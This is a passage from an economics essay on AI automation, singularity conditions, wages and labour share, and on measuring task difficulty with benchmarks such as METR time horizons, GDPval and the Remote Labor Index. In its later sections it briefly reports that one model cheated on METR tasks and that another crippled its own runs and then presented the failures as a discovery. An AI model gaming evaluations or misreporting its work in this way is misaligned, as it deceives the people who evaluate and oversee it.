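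It also requires technology to stay constant. If A improved by 1 percent a year, an almost fully automated economy with a resource share of 10 percent could keep growing by 10 percent a year, since each gain in technology allows more machines to be added. Capital could then still grow faster than a slowly advancing frontier. Trammell and Korinek likewise list the importance of natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of technical change among the factors that determine whether wages rise or fall after full automation.

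### When machines do the research

So far, A has been a fixed number in Korinek and Suh's model, and growth has come only from automation and investment. In another extension, they let machines improve A by doing research. Scientific work has its own distribution of task complexity, and Γ is the share of research tasks below the frontier. New ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = A^θ × K_A^Γ × L_A^(1−Γ),

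where K_A and L_A are the machines and people doing research. The number θ captures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if knowledge makes further discoveries easier and negative if the easy ideas go first.

Suppose A rises by 1 percent. The economy can then support more machines, and over time the stock of capital rises by 1/(1−Φ) percent. Machines do a share Γ of research, so research output rises by Γ/(1−Φ) percent. To keep A growing at the same pace, research output has to rise by 1 − θ percent. If it rises by more, growth speeds up, which raises output further, and so on. Korinek and Suh's condition for a singularity is therefore

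Γ / ((1−Φ)(1−θ)) > 1.

Once the frontier has passed this point, output becomes infinite at a finite date. The next table shows the share of research that machines must do to meet the condition. Jones and Tonetti set the corresponding parameter in their model to −2, which means ideas get harder to find quite quickly.

| Share of production tasks automated | θ = −2 | θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | impossible | 66% |
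| 60% | impossible | 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 10% |
| 99% | 3% | 1% |

With θ at −2 and 60 percent of production automated, even fully automated research isn't enough for a growth explosion. With 90 percent of production automated, automating less than a third of research is enough. Automating production matters so much because output can then be invested in ever more machines, some of which do research. Trammell and Korinek, drawing on a wider set of models, also conclude that fully automating production is enough by itself to raise growth dramatically, while automating research speeds up the change but may not produce it alone.

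Wages rise without bound in this singularity, even if labour is no longer scarce, because the wage then equals the return on capital, A, which goes to infinity. Labour's share of income still falls, because machines multiply much faster than people.

The condition assumes that σ is 1 in both research and production, which Korinek and Suh adopt to keep the mathematics manageable. At σ = 1, unlimited machines would give unlimited output even if they could do only a tenth of all tasks, so unautomated tasks do not limit growth as they do in the other results in this section. If σ were below 1 and automation stopped at, say, 90 percent in both research and production, human scientists would limit the flow of ideas and human workers would limit output, so there would be no singularity. Korinek and Suh also simulate a version in which production tasks are complements, and growth still explodes shortly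 after year 10. In that simulation the automation frontier keeps advancing, which removes the tasks that would otherwise hold back output.

### Why the models disagree about a singularity

Aghion and colleagues proposed this kind of condition before Korinek and Suh, and Trammell and Korinek proved it. Aghion and colleagues concluded more cautiously that explosive growth is possible if AI completely automates both production and research, but that growth is held back while some essential work stays hard to improve.

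The strongest recent argument on the other side comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They replace the single research sector with a network, so that progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better software can help people design better chips, for example, and better chips let researchers run more software. A second loop runs through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither could do so alone.

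In their simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and a singularity arrives within six years. The ceiling gives a reason to be careful with this result. If machines could do only 5 percent of the tasks in making goods, and σ were 0.3, unlimited machines of any quality would raise output by about 8 percent. Under those conditions, software could reach a singularity but output could not. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough, so the argument again depends mostly on the speed of the frontier.

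In Restrepo's model, computation can do all valuable work, and growth settles at a higher rate without reaching a singularity. Growth rises because scientific research can draw on computing power instead of a slowly growing population of scientists. It doesn't keep accelerating because the supply of computing power expands at a steady pace, regardless of the progress it makes possible. If richer economies build chips faster, there is reason to expect more acceleration than in Restrepo's model, at least until energy or materials run short.

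All these models treat research as a quantity, so that more of it means more progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) instead models what kind of research firms choose. Firms can combine ideas that are close together, which is safe and gives small improvements, or far apart, which is risky and gives large ones. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at first firms try more of them. But it also helps their competitors, who can then replace any new product sooner. Beyond some level of automation, firms may stop attempting large advances because they won't have time to profit from them. Progress can still speed up, because small improvements come more often, but in some of the simulations it slows down.

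There is some evidence that AI narrows research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. It found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent. Early adopters may have been more productive anyway, so the threefold figure probably overstates AI's effect. If the narrowing continues, it would act like a lower θ, and the table's second column would be the better guide.

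A singularity is possible even if the tail of tasks is endless. The tail keeps output finite for any given position of the automation frontier, but if research also pushes the frontier forward, the frontier can pass through the entire tail in finite time. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario includes such a case. People always have some tasks left, though their share of all tasks approaches zero, and income still becomes infinite before 2060. Until then, workers receive more than 60 percent of income, because the remaining tasks are weak links that limit output, and only people can do them.

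## Reasons people might keep an advantage

Work might stay with people because machines cannot do it or cost too much, because people want a person to do it, or because it depends on experience that AI systems have no data about. Writers on the future of work often conflate these reasons, as Korinek and Suh do when they suggest that a task might count as too complex to automate because society chooses to keep it human. The reason makes no difference in their baseline equations, but it affects how long the advantage lasts and how much it is worth.

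### Tasks that machines can't do

People have the strongest kind of advantage if there are always more complex tasks left for them to do. If no machine can do a task at any price, nothing caps the pay of the people who can. This requires that human work has no maximum complexity, despite the argument that a finite brain sets one, and that automation reaches more complex tasks more slowly than investors can build new machines. Wages then rise indefinitely, by about 2 percent a year in the business-as-usual scenario.

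The assumption about speed is the weaker of the two. Even with the same tail, wages could collapse if the frontier moved as fast as effective compute and people saved too little.

### Machines that cost more than people

Restrepo drops the endless tail and assumes that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replace a person, and that compute grows without limit. People still earn a wage in this model, because compute used to replace them cannot be used for anything else.

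Restrepo divides work into two kinds. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, output can't keep growing unless the price of that work rises without limit. Examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality, design, judicial work and perhaps academic economics, can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. Compute eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because the fixed number of workers would otherwise limit growth. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

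A common objection appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. On this view, AI should specialize in what it does best and leave the rest to people. Restrepo replies that this ignores size, because a huge country trading with a tiny one still has to make most of what it needs, including the goods in which the tiny country specializes. People can still do useful work, but the cost of doing the same work with compute then sets its price.

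Each worker therefore moves to the task where replacing them would take the most compute, and earns what that compute could have produced elsewhere. The table shows this in the two-task economy with one worker and σ at 0.5. Task A takes 1 unit of compute per unit of output, and task B takes 4.

| Units of compute | Tasks that compute can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
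| 5 | A | 1.67 | 1.39 | 83% |
| 5 | A and B | 2.00 | 0.89 | 44% |
| 500 | A | 2.00 | 1.99 | 99.8% |
| 500 | A and B | 112 | 0.89 | 0.8% |

Once compute can do both tasks, the wage is 0.89 regardless of how much compute there is. This is more than the 0.50 the worker earned with no compute, consistent with Restrepo's guarantee, but well below the wage when compute could do only task A. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) therefore doubt that workers would gain starting from today's economy, where machines already do part of the work.

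In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage falls back to the level it had without machines, because machines match a person at every task. Under that assumption, task B in the example would also take only 1 unit of compute, and the final wage would be 0.50. In Restrepo's model, workers can end up earning more than they would without machines, because some tasks take far more compute to automate than others, and people can move to those.

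Algorithmic progress lowers this wage only if it is faster for the tasks people have moved to than for other tasks. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for both tasks, the worker would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the wage would stay at 0.89.

The weakest premise is that compute and people are the only scarce inputs. If other inputs are scarce too, the floor under wages may not hold. Thompson and colleagues point to rare earth minerals, which more AI labor can't create. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and returns to land and minerals would still rise, but that helps only the people who own the land and minerals.

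Labour's share of income falls to zero even if wages hold up. Once compute can do all work, labour's share of income can't exceed workers' share of the economy's total computation, with each worker counted as the compute needed to replace them. If that is 10^15 FLOP per second, 3.6 billion workers count as 3.6 × 10^24. The world's AI computing capacity was about 10^22 FLOP per second in 2025. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have since 2024, it would match the workforce in about six years, and labour could then receive at most half of income. If AI capacity reached ten times that of the workforce, the limit would be 9 percent. Replacing a person might instead take 10^18 FLOP per second, the top of Restrepo's range, in which case the limit would take about 14 years to fall to half.

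Rich countries may still be at a point where a falling labour share raises wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the share is still above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so more automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In Korinek and Suh's calibration with a fixed stock of capital, however, more automation lowers wages, because wages peak at a labour share of 71 percent and the economy starts below that, at 66 percent.

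Expensive compute can also delay automation. When compute is the limiting factor in Restrepo's model, firms automate a task only once doing so is cheaper than paying people, and total wages rise throughout. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), cited by Thompson and colleagues, estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Decades seems too long for office work, because the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, prices will fall as much in six to nine years as they would in twenty years of halving, which is about a millionfold.

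### Work that people keep for people

Society could also decide that some tasks should stay human even when machines do them well. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples and call these "nostalgic jobs", a term from Korinek and Juelfs (2023). They add a second distribution to their model to describe how far the frontier must advance before society lets machines take over each task.

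Reserving even a small share of tasks for people permanently has a large effect in Korinek and Suh's model. In their calibration, if people kept 5 percent of tasks and machines did the rest, households would keep building machines until there were about 360 units of capital per worker. The wage would settle at about 50, roughly 35 times its starting level, and labour would keep half of national income. Reserving 1 percent would give a wage of about 1,130, because fewer tasks would hold back output.

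These figures depend on the reserved tasks being bottlenecks, which Korinek and Suh assume by treating all tasks as complements. Restrepo instead lists judicial work and hospitality as supplementary. If he is right, a society fifty times richer would still want human judges but would pay nowhere near fifty times as much for them, and wages would level off much sooner. Restrepo seems closer to the truth on most of the usual examples, since people want only so many trials and sermons.

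A government could also slow all automation to 9 percent a year, the pace at which wages grow fastest in Korinek and Suh's calibration. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would not need to intervene for the first 14 years, because until then machines aren't capable of enough automation to keep up a 9 percent pace. By then people do about a tenth of all tasks. Without intervention, machines would take over that tenth within six years, but at the slower pace people would still do 2.6 percent of tasks in year 30.

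Slowing automation reduces output only a little at first, but Korinek and Suh find that the economy eventually loses almost 100 percent of its potential output. Growth in the slowed economy also approaches 18 percent a year, but it always stays slightly below growth in the fully automated economy, so the gap keeps widening. Once the slowed economy produces only 2 percent of its potential, a 2 percent tax on the fully automated economy would raise as much as the slowed one produces. Slowing automation to protect wages therefore makes sense mainly if the owners of the machines won't share the gains. Thompson and colleagues take that risk seriously, since great inequality could give the owners of AI overwhelming political power. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing what it earns.

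People's preference for human workers may also fade. Korinek and Suh report two reasons given by Korinek and Juelfs. If AI judges were clearly fairer and more consistent, it would become hard to defend leaving people's freedom subject to human error. Robots may also become so lifelike that people can't tell them apart from human priests, especially if the robots make a few deliberate mistakes. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from far better medical care because a machine provided it.

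That argument is convincing for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but much less so where people care that a person did the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, because sport depends on human struggle and achievement. A faster robot wouldn't make a footrace between people less interesting.

According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 people about automating 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation by today's AI in about 30 percent of the occupations, and in 58 percent if AI were better and cheaper than a person. Friis and Riley's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguishes objections to poor performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections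 of principle, which don't. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among the occupations that people want to keep human however good AI becomes.

People can oppose AI therapists in a survey without having to pay for a human one, which might be expensive. They also protect only a small group of occupations on principle. The Strategist's *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* reports a similar doubt from the economist Daniel Susskind, who thinks people may value some products because a person made them but is uncertain how many decently paid jobs this would create.

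### Skills learned at first hand

Some economists think AI has a permanent gap in its abilities. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, distinguishes skills that a system can learn from records, such as legal research, from first-personal skills, such as noticing that a student has given up, which come from living through situations. AI learns from records, which contain what a good teacher said but not what it was like to be in the room, so Wong sets AI's data on first-personal skills to zero.

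The effect depends on how the two kinds of skill combine within a task. A customer service agent who answers the question correctly doesn't need much empathy, so one skill can replace the other and AI eventually takes over the task. A doctor giving a cancer diagnosis needs both medical knowledge and the ability to read the patient. In Wong's model, AI with none of the second skill produces nothing of value on such a task, so people keep doing it however cheap compute becomes.

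As AI takes over everything else, spending shifts towards tasks that need first-personal skill, and pay for that skill rises to a finite level. Pay for ordinary cognitive skill falls at first and then recovers, because the remaining human tasks need both kinds. Wong sees an early version of this pattern in the United States, where prices for personal services and education have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than consumer goods prices since 1950.

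Wong gives the example of IKEA, whose chatbot came to handle about 47 percent of customer enquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior designers, which brought in about €1.3 billion. Wong also cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), who gave consultants GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It helped them with 18 tasks, but on another, which involved combining an interview with company data, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

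Neither example shows a permanent limit. IKEA moved its staff to work that chatbots of the time couldn't do well, which is little evidence of what later chatbots can do. The experiment used a model that is now several generations old, and it isn't clear that the model failed for lack of first-hand experience, since a system can read or listen to an interview.

The claim is weakest in assuming that AI has exactly zero first-personal skill. Suppose a task depends equally on book knowledge and first-personal skill, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, and a person with one unit of each produces 1. An AI with one unit of book knowledge and no first-personal skill produces 0, but with just 0.01 units of first-personal skill it produces 0.02. Wong's model gives each task to whoever produces more per dollar, so AI would take this task once it cost less than a fiftieth as much as a worker. If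 AI started at the same price as the worker and its price fell five- to tenfold a year, that would take about two years. With only 0.0001 units of first-personal skill, it would take four or five years.

AI probably has some ability to help a grieving person. It doesn't need to have felt grief to learn which replies help, as long as it can observe how people respond, and systems that talk to millions of people can collect that data. Farboodi and colleagues describe how AI could learn from data produced by doing tasks. A better defence of Wong's conclusion is that output per dollar is the wrong measure. Fifty clumsy conversations can't replace one that helps a family, so people may keep paying for quality long after AI becomes cheaper. But the advantage then lasts only until AI gets good enough.

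### Who keeps the advantage

In their simplest form, most of these arguments treat all workers alike, so an advantage for people in general benefits everyone. The exception is Korinek and Suh's extension with unequal workers, where pay collapses for those who can do only tasks that have been automated.

Suppose machines can do 90 percent of tasks and have overtaken 90 percent of workers. If investment has brought the return on capital down to 0.14, Korinek and Suh's calibration gives the remaining tenth of workers a wage of 13.7 and everyone else 0.14, a tenth of the starting wage of 1.40. The average wage is 1.50, slightly higher than at the start. At 99 percent, the remaining workers earn about 1,130 and the average rises to 11.5, although 99 workers in 100 still earn 0.14. Korinek and Suh put the pay of overtaken workers at 0.50, but that is the return on capital only when labour is abundant.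 In a further variation, workers with more human capital lose the most when the frontier passes them, because all of it becomes worthless at once.

Who has the advantage also depends on the reason for it. Under an endless tail, the people who can do the most complex tasks have it. In Restrepo's model, pay depends on how much compute it would take to replace a skill, so if handling objects takes far more than reasoning, as Moravec's paradox suggests, plumbers could earn more than lawyers. When people pay for human achievement, most of the money may go to a few stars. The Strategist says that in sport and games only the elite are rewarded.

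Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show how high pay for some workers can hide a collapse for workers as a whole. They treat a job as a bundle of core tasks, and a person keeps the job as long as at least one of those tasks still needs a human. If every job has ten core tasks, drawn independently from all tasks, 65 percent of jobs remain when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, about 10 percent when machines can do 99 percent, and 1 percent when they can do 99.9 percent.

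Near full automation, the number of jobs and total labour income both shrink in proportion to the tasks that still need people, so the shrinkage alone does not change average pay per job. Average pay depends instead on how much AI and other capital raise the productivity of the people still working. Suppose the remaining tasks shrink by 10 percent a year and pay in the surviving jobs grows by 5 percent a year. After 30 years, pay per job is more than four times as high, but only 4 percent of the jobs are left, and total labour income has fallen by more than 80 percent. Edhan and Hellman prove that pay per job can rise without limit while total labour income goes to zero.

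People's total labour income can vanish because Edhan and Hellman assume that human and artificial labour are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. The tasks left to people then don't hold back output, so the scarcity of human labour doesn't push up pay as it does in Korinek and Suh's model. With capital's share of income at one third, adding more artificial labour raises people's labour income if the elasticity is below 3 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 3.

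Workers also matter to the economy because their savings help to pay for new machines. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and artificial labour save enough from their own income to keep automation going. An economy can reach this point while people still do many of the tasks, so investors may stop needing workers' savings well before firms stop needing their labour.

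## Measuring the distribution from what AI systems can do

How long people keep an advantage over machines depends on the work that machines can't do yet, and every forecast so far has assumed how the complexity of that work is distributed. Korinek and Suh chose a distribution that matches past growth, while Davidson based his on indirect evidence such as brain sizes. AI systems now do enough paid work that researchers could try to measure the distribution instead.

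### An ideal test

Researchers would begin with a random sample of the tasks people do for pay, choosing each task with probability proportional to the money spent on it. Sampling by pay stops a long list of rare chores from outweighing nursing in the sample. It also suits Korinek and Suh's model, where every task that only people can do receives the same total pay, so each of those tasks has an equal chance of selection.

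Next, they would give each task to a series of AI systems, from small to very large, and record the smallest amount of effective compute with which any system did it as well as a working professional. They would have to count the computation a system uses on the job as well as in training, since developers can use more of one to make up for less of the other. Running costs can be large. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

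For each level of compute, the researchers would then calculate the share of tasks that no system had done, and plot the logarithm of that share against the logarithm of compute. A Pareto tail gives a straight line whose steepness is the tail parameter. A bounded distribution gives a line that bends downwards and falls steeply as compute nears the amount the hardest task requires. If people keep some tasks permanently, perhaps because a law reserves them, the line flattens at those tasks' share of the total.

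Nobody has run this test. Developers rarely disclose the compute behind their best systems. No employer pays separately for an atomistic task, so existing tests use whole assignments. Even a perfect version of the test would have a more basic problem.

### Tasks that leave no reading

When no system can do a task, researchers learn only that it needs more compute than anyone has tried, which could be twice as much or a trillion times as much. Statisticians call this censoring, and it also happens when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Because of it, researchers can't observe the part of the distribution that determines what happens to wages.

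In one hypothetical economy, the tasks people do today follow a bounded distribution, spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, so each tenfold rise automates 10 percent of them. In a second, the tasks follow a Pareto tail with the same initial slope, which requires a λ of 0.043. The table shows the share of today's human work that machines would do in each economy if effective compute grew twelvefold a year.

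| Rise in effective compute | Years | Automated, bounded | Automated, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 orders | 2.8 | 30% | 26% |
| 5 orders | 4.6 | 50% | 39% |
| 8 orders | 7.4 | 80% | 55% |
| 10 orders | 9.3 | 100% | 63% |

After three orders of magnitude the two economies look almost the same, but their wages are forecast to move in opposite directions. In the bounded economy, wages collapse within about nine years. In the Pareto economy, machines take over about 11 percent of the remaining tasks a year, which is below the 18 percent at which wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's calibration. Wages there eventually rise by about 14 percent a year, provided people build machines as fast as the calibration assumes.

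Researchers don't know the starting slope. If they did, a sample of about 500 tasks would be enough to tell 30 percent from 26 with reasonable confidence. But a Pareto economy with a slightly thinner tail (λ = 0.052) fits the early readings much better. It reaches 11, 21 and 30 percent after one, two and three orders of magnitude, against 10, 20 and 30 percent in the bounded economy, and detecting a gap of one percentage point takes several thousand tasks. After ten orders, machines would still do only 70 percent of the tasks in this Pareto economy.

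Benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems for AI, also make work look more bounded than it may be. Every benchmark has a hardest problem, so an AI system can score 100 percent even if human work has no hardest task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These scores show that the automation frontier has passed nearly everything on these lists, but they don't measure how far human work extends.

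### Task length as a stand-in for compute

One way to fill in the missing measurements is to use a property of tasks that people can measure before any machine can do them. The non-profit METR uses the time a task takes a person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines an AI system's 50 percent time horizon as the length, in human working time, of the tasks that the system completes with a 50 percent success rate. People can time themselves on tasks that no machine can do, so the method can rank those tasks too, at least roughly.

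The horizon has grown very fast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR recalls that the record was about five hours in January 2026. She forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

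The length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year if it doubles every 3.6 months. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a task ten times as long needs about twelve times as much compute, so the compute needed rises roughly in proportion to task length. If the doubling continued, in less than two years AI would be able to complete half of year-long tasks, and in a little over three years, half of career-long tasks. The finite-brain argument limits task length to a career, so AI would soon be close to the limit, at least in the kind of work METR tests.

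Difficulty for machines rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between the two. Difficulty hardly changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty flattens again or rises steeply beyond the longest tasks, the extrapolation to a career will be wrong.

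METR's task set includes few long tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original time horizon estimate took people eight hours or less. When METR (2026) revised the set in January, it acknowledged that there were already few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 of the 228 tasks as taking people 16 hours or more.

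The estimates have become very imprecise as a result. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and some of the human times behind it were estimated rather than measured. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not give a reliable figure because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert lists a horizon of 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At tenfold growth a year, the gap between the extremes equals about 17 months of progress.

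The growth rate is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, the times for long tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could change too.

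The larger problem is that the tasks represent only some kinds of work. METR chose them to cover skills for research and software engineering, and a program can mark most of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, such as clicking through a website. However, these horizons grow at about the same rate, so at the current pace the gap is a delay of about two years. In Korinek and Suh's terms, the visual tasks have a similar distribution, shifted towards higher complexity.

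*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November 2026, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the press coverage. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models came close to the required standard for designing tests, which models a year earlier had clearly missed, so this work may be only moderately beyond what current models can do.

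Judgment is hard to place on the graph because nobody can grade it quickly. METR (2026) rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, but only on verifiable tasks. It based the rating mainly on information from Anthropic and one task about training a small language model quickly. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain hard to establish.

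### Paid work that experts judge

OpenAI's GDPval comes closest to sampling work by pay. It covers 44 occupations, chosen largely for their total wages, from the sectors that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and other professionals compare an AI system's result with a person's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the human experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

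Parity doesn't show what share of the work AI can do. A system that produces the better result half the time on every task has the same score as one that always wins on half the tasks and always loses on the rest. The first system might be able to take over every task with a little checking, while the second could take over only half of them. GDPval also gives each system a clear brief and the files it needs, so it doesn't measure the work of finding out what a client wants, and it covers little physical work.

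The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including graphic design, architecture, video animation and 3D modelling. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best score was 2.5 percent. It had risen to only about 4 percent before July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent, according to Anthropic figures reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

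Early in 2026, AI matched professionals on GDPval but failed on more than 95 percent of the index, though both are meant to sample paid work that people do on computers. The gap arises mostly because GDPval contains well-specified assignments and the index contains complete projects. It is larger than any gap between the bounded and Pareto curves in the earlier example.

The index is still the closest measure we have of the remaining share over time. The share of projects left to people fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent in a year. If effective compute grew twelvefold over that year, λ is about 0.2, close to the value that fits Davidson's evidence and far too high for business as usual. Hinchcliffe notes that the score has doubled about every three months but warns against projecting this to 2030. The doubling can't continue for more than about four months, because the score would then pass 100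 percent.

The line also seems to bend downward. Between October and July the remaining share fell at a rate that would remove 20 percent of it in a year, and between July and November at a rate that would remove 63 percent. A bounded distribution would produce such a bend, but two other explanations also fit. First, the whole bend depends on one model, Fable 5.2, since the rate would not have increased if Opus 5.5 had been the best system in November. Second, Fable 5.2 may have used far more compute than its rivals. The graph uses dates because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute each system used.

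The other explanation is the size of a project. If a project has ten steps and one bad step spoils it, the score stays near zero until AI can do most of the steps, then rises quickly. The table is based on the assumption that each step succeeds independently, which is too simple because a system that draws badly will do so in every drawing.

| Date | Best score on projects | Projects left to people | Steps AI can do, if each project has ten |
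|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 69% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | 83.9% | 83% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 92% |

A sixteenfold jump in the score would then reflect a rise from 69 to 92 percent in the share of steps AI can do. The same results could look like a sudden breakthrough or the end of a long, gradual advance, depending on the unit of work.

### The same agents in everyday work

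AI companies have started to measure how well their systems do the tasks that employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen reports that the agents finish 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of trained models. All these tasks come from one company, and most are the kind of work that AI does best.

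Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with METR's horizons. The essay estimates the horizons METR has not measured from a general index of AI ability. For the best models on 1 September, this gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which work out at about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both sides, and the essay finds that the gap grew between June and October.

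An 80 percent threshold is awkward for comparing the two, though. Employees sometimes request impossible tasks or describe tasks too vaguely for anyone to do them. If more than a fifth of requests were like this, no system could reach 80 percent, however short the tasks. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Benchmarks have the opposite bias, because their designers remove tasks that nobody can mark. Real work is the better sample for the distribution, but any flat end it produces would partly reflect bad instructions.

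The OpenAI figures also suggest that the length of a task matters less in real work than in METR's tests. Success falls from 80 percent at about 12 minutes to 46 percent at about three hours, fifteen times as long. If that pattern is typical, the time a task takes a human is a weak guide to its complexity, and we can infer little from a long horizon about the many short tasks that AI systems still fail.

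Epoch AI has run the same kind of test on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65 percent of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Epoch AI would have sent all of that work back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output so tightly that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, and none met the standard.

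Hong and colleagues caution against using partial scores, such as 65 percent, to estimate the complexity of tasks in the tail that AI can't yet do. The models may be meeting the easy criteria first, so the remaining 35 percent could need more compute than everything before it.

They also removed a basic chart-making task from the set, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking the best models, but it is a mistake when measuring the distribution. If every task were removed once AI mastered it, the measured share of automated work would stay near zero even as AI took over more tasks.

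Another way to estimate how far tasks lie beyond the frontier is to ask the people who do them when AI will succeed. In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried the best agents on three of his own tasks, and they failed at all three. He guessed that AI had even odds of rebuilding the interactive website of the *GATE* model by late 2027, copying an article from one website editor to another by mid-2028, and writing a publishable article by around the start of 2029. If the frontier grows twelvefold a year, his dates imply that the tasks were roughly two to three orders of magnitude beyond it in early 2026.

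That would be a narrow tail, but Ho warned that the list did not cover the whole job. If AI wrote good interview questions, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups in a live conversation. People often notice such tasks only after automation has removed the ones around them, so a sample from today's job descriptions probably misses part of the tail.

### Sudden waves or a steady rise

The shape of the distribution also affects how workers experience automation. If many tasks need nearly the same compute, AI goes from failing to succeeding at them within a short time, and the effect is concentrated in one group of jobs. If compute requirements vary widely, AI's success rate rises slowly across most work at once.

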